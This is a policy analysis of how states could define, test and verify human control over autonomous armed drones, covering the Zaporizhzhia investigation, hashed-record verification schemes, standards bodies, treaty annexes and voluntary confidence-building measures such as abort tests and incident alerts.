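Armies lose many drones, and their enemies can collect the remains. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, images and video, and specialists can trace its components. If it has no means of receiving remote commands, Kallenborn regards that as strong evidence that it operated autonomously. If it has no specialised AI chip, that would be strong evidence that it lacks autonomous capabilities, though simple target-seeking programs can run on ordinary processors. Finding an AI chip does not settle whether the drone operated autonomously. Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson computer in a Russian Geranium-2 drone, but United24 Media reports that the drone also had upgraded video streaming, so an operator may have been watching.

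Investigators had much better evidence after a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation and lists the findings of Ukrainian officials and experts. The drones used in the attack carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside the drones that cost a few hundred dollars each.

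The computer was not encrypted, so the experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code showing which kinds of object it had learned to attack. They concluded that operators had sent it to a particular petrol station, where it would choose its own target, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching its target.

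This evidence bears directly on whether anyone has used an autonomous weapon, which the UN and the ICRC told reporters they could not confirm. It also fits the distinction the GGE's chair drew, because the operators apparently specified a category of target and the drone chose the individual object. But it comes from one side in a war. Nvidia confirmed from photographs what the hardware was, but the photographs don't show what software it ran. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, and their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. A neutral laboratory with access to all the parts could make the evidence much stronger.

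The investigators were also lucky that Russia had not encrypted the computers. Kallenborn warns that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and that specialists have fewer reference copies of military software than of commercial software. If the computers had been encrypted, the missing antennas would still have suggested autonomy, but the investigators might not have recovered the list of targets. Investigators also cannot learn from wreckage what the operators knew before launch, such as how many people they expected to be at the petrol station.

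### False and missing records

The Gubrud–Altmann scheme could preserve that kind of information if somebody recorded it honestly. A matching hash proves that a record hasn't changed since its hash was stored, but the record may have been false from the start. The state doesn't know which attacks the organisation will check, so to lie it would have to fabricate a record for every autonomous attack as it happened. This makes lying harder, but software could generate the footage automatically, or a soldier could sit at the console and press a button whenever the computer picked a target.

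A state could more simply attack with a weapon that has no glass box. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, and Altmann adds inspections of bases, observers at manoeuvres, witness reports and internet searches. If a bystander films a strike, the organisation can look for an identifier from about the same time. But in a war with 3,000 drone attacks a day, there is one every 29 seconds on average, so the organisation would almost certainly find an identifier even if the weapon in the video had no glass box. It would have to request the original record and check whether it shows the same place as the video.

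In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that drones had killed Russian soldiers without human direction in a test two years earlier. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that the test involved ten drones and killed at least two soldiers. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) still treats the report as unconfirmed. If it is true, a lethal test stayed out of public view for about two years. That would give less reason for confidence in what Gubrud and Altmann expected in 2013, that states would find it hard to conceal autonomous weapons of real military value because these would need extensive development and testing.

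Nobody at a console could have recorded that attack, because "there is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Once investigators knew of the attack, it would be easy to judge under Gubrud and Altmann's treaty, because an attack without a human order breaks the rule.

Jamming makes human control harder to check. A pilot may mark a vehicle and then lose contact with the drone for the last kilometre, which takes 40 seconds at 25 metres per second. The console records which vehicle the pilot chose, but only the drone's own data could show whether it hit that vehicle, and the explosion destroys that data.

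If the eventual instrument allows people to exercise control before launch, the scheme will need a different record. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once a drone is jammed, only decisions made before launch matter for liability, and fears that operators could escape responsibility because they never saw the target. A glass box could hash those decisions at launch, including the search area, the target description, the time limit and the crew's estimate of the number of civilians nearby. Investigators could later judge whether the decisions were reasonable, even if the drone left no trace.

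The number of drones also makes inspection difficult. Kallenborn notes that Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million. Inspectors could not examine a million glass boxes, most of which would soon explode with their drones, so they would have to concentrate on the consoles, where a dishonest state can most easily stage a human decision. Cost is less of a problem. Altmann considers the extra cost of the scheme negligible beside the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons, which may well be right for large reusable aircraft. For a million cheap drones, a $20 box on each would add $20 million, which a large army could afford.

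### Judging the operator's decision

Even an authentic video of an operator's hand on the controls does not show that the operator exercised any judgment. Gubrud and Altmann saw this problem in the 2012 US military directive, which relied on an operator to "select" targets without clarifying what that meant in practice. They ask whether an operator who sees only one group of possible targets could simply say "Go".

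They propose standards for the decision. The commander must hold fire without enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians and weigh the expected harm, and the operator must refuse to use a weapon without positive control over it. The operator might have to take a clear physical action to start the attack, and another to select the target if there is more than one candidate. The proposal would also allow a ban on control through brain-computer interfaces, because the record could hardly show what the operator had decided.

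The record includes what was on the screen, so investigators can check part of this. The decision was probably informed if the operator watched a sharp picture of a tank for a minute, but probably not if the screen showed a grey smudge and the order came after one second. Two investigators could easily disagree about cases between these extremes, just as two evaluators can disagree about the meaning of an order.

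One of their standards would also rule out much existing equipment. It would require commanders to reach their judgement without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or even preprocessed data, but modern cameras process every image before anyone sees it. Negotiators would probably have to permit some processing and require the console to record both the original image and the computer's suggestion. Investigators could then at least see how often the operator disagreed with the computer.

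### When a state refuses

Altmann expects a state to hand over its records to demonstrate its compliance. A guilty state would gain by refusing. An innocent state accused of a massacre by autonomous weapons would have good reason to cooperate, but it might also refuse because the records show how it fights. The delay of about a year is meant to remove that danger, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022, has lasted longer than that, and a year-old recording could still reveal current tactics. The organisation could wait until a war ended, but by then the control stations, and the government that promised access to them, might no longer exist.

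A treaty could count refusing the request as a breach, but other states would still have to decide whether to impose sanctions, and the accused state might have powerful allies. There is also no treaty organisation to make the request.

Such a treaty would not be unusual in having weak enforcement. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University examined 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect several rules without oversight, including the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But those weapons offer an army little that it cannot get by other means, whereas a drone that keeps attacking when the enemy jams its radio may decide a battle.

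### The dispute over verification

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence judged that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", but proposed looking for technical means that might change this. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021) examined mechanisms for ensuring compliance. Gubrud had already complained in 2014 that people might dismiss a ban as unverifiable without considering the scheme for verifying it. Altmann adds that opponents of arms control have sometimes used alleged verification problems as a pretext.

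Altmann's claim that verification is possible covers only past attacks and depends on a treaty that requires states to keep records, so he and the commission disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia weighs against calling human control in past attacks unverifiable in every case, because outsiders found strong signs of autonomy without any cooperation from Russia. But they relied on an unencrypted computer and drones that failed to explode, and verification under a treaty cannot depend on having such evidence.

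Some parts of the record-keeping scheme already exist. Hash functions and digital time stamps are in everyday use, and Altmann says that armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks. Glass boxes that rival states would trust still need development, as do the rules for weapons that destroy themselves. Altmann also calls for a systematic study of cheating. Researchers are working on related tools for nuclear weapons. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would use cryptography to track individual warheads without revealing their secrets. The comparison with drones is limited, because a small drone may last only one flight, while a warhead can sit in storage for years.

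Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers could start with simulations, and that hardware tests would need the cooperation of states, perhaps on the model of the Norwegian and British exercises. No trial of the scheme seems to have been published. In a small first trial, a crew might carry out 100 simulated attacks, secretly let the computer choose the target in 20 of them, and try to make all the records look alike. If investigators identified only four of the 20, they would need 299 records to have a 95% chance of catching a state that broke the rule in 5% of its attacks, instead of the 59 they would need if they recognised every breach.

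## Which organisations could write and maintain the standard

Someone has to define an abort order before anyone can count how many a drone obeyed, and has to revise that definition as drones change. Several organisations could do this work, but they differ in membership, voting rules, speed and access to secret information, and in whether they deal with weapons.

| Body | Members | Weapons work | How it decides | Speed | Secret data |
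|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies, including the American, Chinese and Russian ones | No | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, with at most a quarter of all votes against | About three years | None |
| IEEE | Engineers and companies | No | 75% of votes | Four or five years | None |
| NATO | 32 allied governments | Yes | Consensus, then adoption by each ally | Several years | Some, from allies |
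| A defence ministry | One government | Yes | Its own decision | Months | All of its own |
| A treaty's technical body | The treaty's parties | Yes | As the treaty lays down | Starts once the treaty exists | Whatever the treaty allows |

ISO could write the standard with China and Russia voting on it, but it receives no weapons data. NATO and the defence ministries have this data, but if they wrote the standard, their rivals would have no part in drafting it.

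### The ISO/IEC specification on controllability

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on artificial intelligence, which wrote the technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024). It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning. The system must show the controller its state, and accept and carry out instructions that change that state. For instance, a drone would have to report that it had begun an attack, and break off when told to.

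The specification also defines terms for describing an intervention. A "control point" is a switch, function or receiver through which the controller acts. The "cost of control" includes the time and energy an intervention uses.

These definitions contain no numerical limits. According to the introduction, control should ideally be transferred within "reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits". Later clauses cover levels of controllability and functional testing, and the annexes give examples of test documentation. A weapons standard would need to specify how many seconds a transfer can reasonably take for a particular kind of drone.

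Some of the definitions would cause trouble in a treaty. The controller can be an "authorized human or another external agent", so a drone would count as controllable even if only another program could stop it. A system is in an "out of control state" when it cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because communications have broken down. A jammed drone flying its last kilometre towards a vehicle that a pilot chose would therefore be out of control. Israel would probably disagree, because it accepts judgment exercised before launch.

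Government agencies may use TS 8200, and Canada has adopted it as a national standard, according to the AI Standards Hub's *CSA ISO/IEC TS 8200*. But the introduction mentions only the fields of health care, education, clean energy and sustainable living. The committee would need military experts to adapt the standard for military use, and those experts could not tell their Chinese and Russian colleagues much about how their own countries' weapons fail.

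### The IEEE vocabulary and Brazil's proposal

The IEEE, an engineers' association based in New York, published IEEE 7007, a vocabulary for robot ethics, in 2021. The vocabulary is an ontology, a set of concepts and relationships defined precisely enough for a computer to process. In it, an agent applies a plan, which consists of actions and must satisfy norms. Robots and people are both kinds of agent.

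The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held a webinar on the IEEE 7007 standard in May 2022. The webinar, *Towards Ethically Driven Robotics and Automation Systems*, suggested that the standard could inform the GGE's discussions of human-machine interaction and accountability. Brazil made a formal proposal in a working paper of 1 March 2024, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists among that year's documents. It submitted a second paper with almost the same title in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Both papers present IEEE 7007 as a possible building block for confidence-building measures on autonomous weapons.

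Prestes, Sánchez-Pi and Martinez (2025), in *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding*, support the same approach and suggest that a vocabulary might help because governments could use an ontology to exchange information about situations, norms and laws at different levels of detail. Suppose Brazil tells a neighbour that its patrol drones have a plan for losing radio contact. If the two countries share definitions, the neighbour knows that "plan" means a list of actions rather than just a statement of intent, and can ask for each action. Edson Prestes belongs to the IEEE's standards association, so the paper's recommendation to base the debate on such standards is not neutral.

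IEEE 7007 cannot yet do this for weapons. Prestes and colleagues acknowledge that its terms are few and generic, and they sketch an extension in which each military task has goals, legal requirements, a level of command and one or more agents responsible for the outcome. Because robots count as agents, a government could name a machine as the responsible agent. A military version would need to require that the responsible agent be a person.

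IEEE 7007 does not set any scores either. However, the IEEE's transparency standard, 7001, describes "measurable, testable levels" so that assessors can determine how far a system complies, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). The IEEE could write a similar scale for control, but it would take time. Its robotics society began work on ontologies in 2010 and published its first standard in 2015. In five years, an army that updated its drones' software every week would issue about 260 versions.

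### NATO agreements and national rules

NATO already standardises the way people control drones. Its standardisation agreement 4586 lets one ally's ground station work with another ally's aircraft, and defines five levels of access, from receiving the drone's data indirectly to controlling the whole flight, including launch and recovery. These levels describe what a station can command, but an operator with full access may still be too busy to stop a mistaken attack. NATO could build on its research into human control to add performance tests, and allies could share some secret results.

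Russia would be very unlikely to accept a NATO document as the basis for judging its weapons. But military standards have become international ones before. ISO's first quality-management standards, published in 1987, were based on a British standard that had itself developed from rules Western armed forces imposed on their suppliers. NATO members could likewise propose a test method to ISO and let other countries amend it, provided the method revealed nothing secret.

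Individual states can act faster. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets policy for developing and using autonomous weapons. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart of decisions that officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits. The directive's central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which it does not quantify. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill that would write the same phrase into law.

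On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington research institute CSIS. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that carries out the attack. No international body could revise a standard every year. But such frequent revision also makes the directive a poor foundation for a treaty, because one government could change everyone's definitions.

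However, national wording does spread to international drafts. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) found the directive's new definition in draft articles that the United States and five allies had proposed to the GGE. By 2025, the United States and ten allies were sponsoring draft articles under a similar title. The 2023 revision also shortened "human operator" to "operator" in the definition, and the GGE's characterisation uses "operator" alone too. The shorter term is harmless as long as every reader assumes that an operator is a person, but TS 8200 shows that engineers do not always assume this about a controller.

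China and Russia seem to have published no test rules of comparable detail. Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons that use artificial intelligence in 2022, and China has set out general principles in position papers. Neither the concept nor the papers contain a test procedure that a foreign laboratory could compare with its own.

### How a standard enters a treaty

A treaty can refer to a standard, include it in an annex, or give a body the power to write and revise it.

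When one ISO document cites a dated edition of another, only that edition applies, whereas an undated citation always means the latest edition. Suppose a treaty of 2028 cites the 2028 edition of an abort test, and an enemy then finds a kind of jamming that the test does not include. ISO might publish a better test in 2031, but the parties would have to keep using the old one until they amended the treaty. An undated citation would bring in the new test at once, but it would also let ISO's members, some of them from outside the treaty, change what the parties had to do.

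World trade law refers to standards more loosely, without naming any. The agreement on technical barriers to trade requires states to base their product rules on relevant international standards where these exist. *From transparency to standards* (Azevedo, 2025) describes how the agreement's committee has become a forum where governments discuss one another's planned AI regulations. But the agreement exempts the specifications that governments write for their own purchases, and governments buy most weapons.

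The closest precedent for an annex is in the CCW itself, whose parties added a technical annex to their protocol on mines in 1996. Under that annex, no more than 10% of the anti-personnel mines that a party scatters from aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. By the earlier calculation, testers would need to test 29 mines without a failure to demonstrate the first figure with 95% confidence, and 2,995 to demonstrate the second.

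China, Israel, Russia and the United States have all joined that protocol, so governments that resist rules on human control have accepted numerical reliability limits on another weapon. Under its 2023 mandate, which UNODA reproduces, the GGE had to take existing protocols into account. The precedent is limited because testing a self-destruct timer doesn't show how commanders make decisions, and the protocol has no inspectors to check the percentages. States could also give themselves nine years to comply.

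An ordinary annex soon goes out of date. The mines protocol took 31 months to come into force after its adoption, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for technical changes to its annexes. If its executive council recommends a change, the change takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days, in which case the full conference decides. In November 2019 the parties added the Novichok nerve agents to the lists of controlled chemicals. The change came into force the following June without any parliament having to ratify it.

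Civil aviation goes further by giving a permanent body the power to set standards. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts them by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states disapproves. A state that cannot comply must notify the others of the difference. Under a similar rule for drones, a state might report that its drones take three seconds to break off an attack instead of two. However, the aviation treaty excludes military aircraft, and governments are likely to be less willing to let an outside body set standards for their weapons.

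It is probably best to put the definitions and the obligation in the treaty, where they change slowly, and the test scenarios and time limits in an annex that a technical body can revise. The body would need a faster procedure for newly discovered failures, such as a jamming signal that blocks abort orders. It could also help states without laboratories. Replying to a survey by the United Nations (2024), Argentina called for shared assessment criteria and for help closing gaps in states' ability to carry out assessments.

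### Civilian exclusions and company influence

Civilian regulators are already funding much of the work on testing AI, but their rules do not cover weapons. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk AI system with a stop button or a similar procedure, and European standards bodies are writing the details. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble says international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force, but the GGE's draft international text contains no limits or tests.

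The Act's military exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the Act would apply to an army's surveillance drone if a police force borrowed it. A manufacturer that sells to both armies and police forces might therefore test its drone's stop function to the civilian standard. A military standard could reuse that test, but the test is unlikely to cover an enemy jamming the signal.

Companies are another difficulty because they employ many of the experts who write technical standards. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that AI providers increasingly set the standards for measuring their own systems. Suppose a drone's radio takes 0.9 seconds to deliver an abort order through interference, and the drone then takes 1.4 seconds to turn away. If the clock starts when the crew sends the order, the total is 2.3 seconds and the drone fails a two-second limit. If it starts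 when the drone receives the order, the drone passes. The manufacturer may propose the second method, and its engineers could defend it as a fair test of their product, since somebody else made the radio.

A committee writing the standard should include the companies that make military AI, because they know how their systems fail. It could let them propose tests and supply data, but allow only members with no commercial interest to vote on limits. Government laboratories would then need enough specialists to notice when a definition favoured a supplier, which may be the hardest condition to meet.

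### Consensus and the single objector

In the CCW, one government can hold up the rest. In September 2025, Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland drafted a statement in favour of moving towards negotiations, and more than 40 parties supported it (UNODA, 2025). More than a year later, the CCW parties still could not agree on the word "negotiate". The GGE on LAWS also worked on the understanding that no wording was settled until all of it was. If a list of test definitions became part of the text, a dispute over something else could block it.

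Majority voting at ISO would produce a standard sooner because members can outvote an objector, but ISO standards are voluntary, so Russia could ignore the result. This may be acceptable at first, because if thirty armies used a test method, their results would give governments that joined later evidence about whether it worked.

Technical work has sometimes gone ahead under consensus rules. In 1976 the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that also worked by consensus, set up a group of seismologists from both sides of the Cold War. They designed a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions and ran three large trials of it before states completed the comprehensive test ban in 1996. Governments that did not want a ban could let the seismologists carry on, because the trials committed nobody to a treaty. A similar group working on tests of human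 control would need the same assurance that its work would not commit states to a treaty.

### Starting with shared words

Such a group could begin with vocabulary. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) distinguishes standards that establish terminology from those that set requirements. A requirement to break off "before engagement" means little until states define "engagement", because two governments could honestly report different intervention times for the same drone. Suppose the drone selects a lorry, begins its dive 12 seconds later and hits the lorry 20 seconds after selecting it. One government considers the dive the start of the engagement and reports that operators have 12 seconds to intervene. Another considers the impact the start and reports 20 seconds.

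Prestes and colleagues give a broader reason for agreeing on definitions early. Negotiators who define a subject differently will always find counterexamples to each other's proposals, and each may be right by their own definition. A ban on AI systems with a certain behaviour would miss any system that the definition of AI left out. It might also miss a swarm if it covered only explicitly programmed behaviour, because simple machines can produce complicated behaviour together, as ants do when building a nest.

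The existing vocabulary is a mess. Boardman and McNeish list four verbs, five adjectives and nine nouns that people combine into phrases such as "ensuring appropriate human involvement", giving 180 possible combinations. ISO/IEC had to explain in TS 8200 that other documents in the same family use "control" to mean managing an organisation's risks. In the United States, commentators and officials routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

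But vagueness can be useful to diplomats. Prestes and colleagues acknowledge that drafters sometimes choose it to leave room for future cases, and the GGE might not have reached consensus in September had it defined "control and human judgment" precisely. A definition can also create an obligation indirectly. The United States told the GGE that states understand "human control" differently and that IHL does not require it, as Reaching Critical Will reported. It wanted the group to spell out existing legal duties instead of adopting the term as a standard.

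A technical group could avoid that quarrel by leaving "human control" undefined and concentrating on the words that testers need.

| Term | What the definition has to settle |
|---|---|
| Operator | Whether a program can be one |
| Abort order | Whether an order that jamming blocks still counts |
| Time to break off | Whether the clock starts when the crew sends the order or when the drone receives it |
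| Engagement | Whether it begins with the choice of target, the dive or the explosion |

Even this short list would expose disagreements. In 2018 China told the GGE that a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon only if, among other things, nobody can stop it once it has started. A drone that obeys abort orders would fall outside that definition, and so would every other weapon for which an abort test is useful. The vocabulary would therefore have to apply to armed drones in general, whatever governments call them.

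## Using the metrics for confidence-building without a treaty

A government can define an abort order, test its drones against the definition and publish the results without waiting for the GGE to finish its draft in 2028. It can also stop at any time, so voluntary disclosure proves less than a treaty inspection would. A neighbour may still learn enough from the results to avoid mistaking a malfunctioning drone for an attack.

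### Six disclosures, from least to most revealing

Publishing a test method reveals the least, because a rival learns which conditions an army worries about but not how its drones perform in them. It can still expose a gap. If the method covers jamming on three frequency bands, an enemy may try a fourth. An army could also publish a demanding procedure and use an easier one, and outsiders would probably not notice until its drones failed in public. The main benefit of publishing is that other laboratories can try the method on their own drones and find faults in the method.

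Exchanging definitions reveals slightly more because the other side can ask questions. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) describes a project that drew on 47 experts from six continents. It defines human agency as the capacity to understand and foresee what a system will do, to decide in time, and to act in a way that affects the system. A government could use these parts to explain what its figures cover. An abort rate of 96%, for example, concerns only the capacity to act. Another government might later quote a definition as an admission about what the law requires. A misleading definition would become apparent when the state applied it. If a government defines an abort as ending the attack without an explosion, it cannot then count a drone that blew up in an empty field as an abort.

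A rival that receives an incident report learns that a system failed, and roughly where and when. If the rival's jamming caused the failure, the report also confirms that the jamming worked. But a false incident report is easier to expose than a false description of a test method, because the rival may have tracked the system on its own radar.

Sahoo also wants governments to publish aggregate CQS statistics, but doesn't specify which ones. An average would be a poor choice, because it would hide a few badly controlled missions among many good ones. The number of missions in each response level would be more informative, but also more useful to an enemy. If the share of missions scoring below 0.6 rises from 2% to 9% in the month after the enemy introduces a new jammer, the enemy knows that the jammer is worth building. Publishing the statistics a year late would reduce this danger.

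A neighbour can check some reported statistics against what it sees. If a state reports that it loses control of one drone flight in 1,000, and it makes 2,000 flights a year near the border, at most about two drones a year should stray across on average. If the neighbour counts seven in a year, either the state has been very unlucky or the figure is wrong. With a true average of two a year and independent failures, seven or more would stray across in only about one year in 220.

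When a state invites observers to a demonstration, they see the drone itself. Suppose the host flies 20 simulated attacks and lets the visitors decide when to call each one off. If the drone aborts every time, they can be 95% confident only that it aborts on at least 86% of orders in those conditions, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. A demonstration is therefore better evidence that the abort function exists than of how reliable it is. The visitors can also film the drone's turns and antennas, which may interest them more than the abort function does. They would struggle to tell whether the host had hand-picked the crew, though later failures at the border would make them doubt the demonstration.

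Lodging hashed records with a trusted intermediary, such as a neutral government, reveals almost nothing at first. This step comes last because the state promises to disclose the original records later, and those records show how it fights. If the state lodges one hash per mission, the number of hashes also reveals how often the army flies. It could instead lodge one hash a day, computed from the list of that day's mission hashes.

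A more serious weakness is that a state in a voluntary scheme may open only the records that make it look good. The state could promise in advance to open the record of any flight that crosses a border, so that a refusal would look suspicious. The intermediary's main job is to read the secret originals and tell the neighbour honestly whether they support the state's explanation. It need not guard the hashes, which the state could print in a newspaper.

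### Reporting a loss of control

Sahoo models incident reporting on aviation, which has two reporting systems. Under international rules, the country where a serious accident happens must notify the other countries concerned, such as the one that registered the aircraft. Investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days, and they aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. In the United States, pilots can also report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

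Both systems help engineers and pilots learn from mistakes, but they are far too slow to prevent a military response. A military version would need to send an alert within minutes and a fuller report later.

Sahoo's river-crossing mission can illustrate the difference if the river is a border between two invented states, Northland and Southland. Northland flies eight unarmed surveillance drones along its own bank. To draw the drones away, smugglers feed them false data about a target on the other side.

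| Time | What happens | Southland without an alert | Southland with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:23 | Three drones turn towards the supposed target | Sees three drones change course together | The same |
| 14:28 | Northland tells them to disregard it; two obey, and the third crosses the river and circles a radar station | Suspects scouting before an attack | The same |
| 14:29 | Northland limits all eight drones to reversible actions | Puts its artillery on alert | Learns that one unarmed drone is not obeying, that the other seven will stay north of the river, and that Northland expects the stray to turn back by 14:35 |
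| 14:33 | Northland resets the third drone's beliefs and it turns back | Assumes the drone has finished scouting, and shells its control station | Sees it leave on time |

In the version without an alert, Northland has no idea why Southland shelled it, and may reply to what looks like an unprovoked attack.

The Control Quality Score falls from 0.92 to 0.58 by 14:29, but this adds little to the alert because Southland needs to know whether the drone is armed and when it will leave. Northland could make the message more convincing by giving Southland permission to shoot the drone down, which Northland would be reluctant to do if it wanted the pictures. The measurements are more useful in the fuller report, where Northland could explain that false data misled the drone and that the drone carried out only 40% of the correction. If Northland had already published how long it usually takes to regain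 control of a drone, Southland could also judge whether the promise of 14:35 was plausible.

Northland could also send such alerts as a cover for spying. It might succeed once or twice, but Southland would become suspicious if the drones strayed more often than Northland's statistics implied, or always strayed over radar stations.

A missile accident shows why alerts should be prompt. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that came down more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. India acknowledged the accident two days later, and Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, complained that India had not told it at once. India at first blamed a technical malfunction, but that August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. Since early explanations often change, an alert should contain only what the sender knows, such as the weapon's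 position and course, and leave the cause to the later report.

Sahoo's domestic proposals could help keep that later report honest. The technical details of an incident would stay classified, but civilian overseers would learn that it had happened, who was accountable and what the military had corrected. If a government told other states that a malfunction was to blame but told its own overseers that an officer was, its parliament could expose the discrepancy.

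### What states have already agreed

Governments have made several voluntary commitments on military AI, but none of them measures human control.

| Arrangement | Status | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| US-led political declaration (2023) | Non-binding; 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024 | None |
| REAIM summits (2023, 2024, 2026) | Non-binding; support fell in 2026 | None |
| US–China statement on nuclear use (2024) | A political commitment by two leaders | None |
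| UN exchanges on military AI (2026) | Discussion only | None |
| US–China channel for AI incidents (2026) | Agreed in September | No published threshold for an incident |
| Vienna Document (2011) | Politically binding, but Russia no longer supplies its data | Troops and weapons |

Under the US-led declaration, states should test military AI rigorously throughout its life and be able to disengage or switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An abort test would suit the second measure well, but the declaration prescribes no method and requires no reports.

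REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The Hague summit produced a call to action in 2023. The Seoul summit produced a "blueprint" in 2024, which 61 states endorsed. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China did not. That text encouraged states to share information about their national oversight where security allowed, so willing states could exchange test methods under it.

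Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define control or provide a way to verify it. No government is likely to let a rival test its nuclear command system, so each country will probably have to trust the other to keep this commitment.

The United States and China went further on AI incidents in 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed at their September summit to set up the channel and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details, and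 it is unclear whether an alert about a stray drone would go through the AI channel or through the military crisis communications.

Before a further meeting in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Such an exchange would resemble the first two disclosures, although he was apparently referring to commercial models, not weapons. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com story, adds that Donald Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and competition as obstacles, but reports that experts see room for cooperation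 on crisis management.

States and campaigners held informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, according to Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026). UNIDIR then announced a forum for governments, companies and others, to start in October. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the institute's head was vague about what the forum would do. But the centre that runs it has funding from all five major nuclear powers, including Russia, so it could conceivably host a shared test method. UNIDIR is also drafting voluntary guidelines for companies that build military AI.

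Cybersecurity offers a modest precedent. Since 2024 the UN has run a directory of official contacts for governments to reach during a cyber incident, and a similar directory for military AI would cost very little. Lopez Conte (2026), in *From Cyberspace to AI*, looks to the UN's cybersecurity work for lessons about confidence-building in military AI.

States have the most practical experience with the Vienna Document. Its 57 participants, which include the United States, Russia and nearly all of Europe, agreed to exchange data on their forces every year. They announce exercises of at least 9,000 troops and invite observers to those of at least 13,000. They also agreed to explain hazardous military incidents, and to demonstrate each new type of major weapon to the others within a year of deploying it. Those last two commitments could extend to attack drones, though the drafters were thinking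 of tanks, artillery and combat aircraft.

States have evaded the Vienna Document's troop thresholds, and they might evade a minimum control score in the same way. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for a joint exercise in 2017, just below the threshold for inviting observers, and several NATO governments believed the true figure was far higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document to ask Russia about the troops near its border. Russia's failure to answer was a warning, but the document gave Ukraine no means of acting on it, and Russia invaded less than two weeks after the request.

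### Whether voluntary exchange helps or delays a treaty

Supporters of voluntary exchange argue that it builds the habits and data a treaty would need. The history of the Vienna Document partly supports this. In 1975, 35 states agreed at Helsinki to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops, but let each host decide whether to invite observers. By 1986 they had lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted inspections that a host could not refuse. Officers who had already visited each other's exercises presumably found these terms easier to accept, although Mikhail Gorbachev's change of Soviet policy probably mattered at least as much.

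The stronger argument is that sharing results would give negotiators data they lack. Nobody knows what abort rate a typical army achieves with a typical drone, so negotiators who set a minimum now may ban many existing drones or none. Results from even a few states would help, provided they included the failures.

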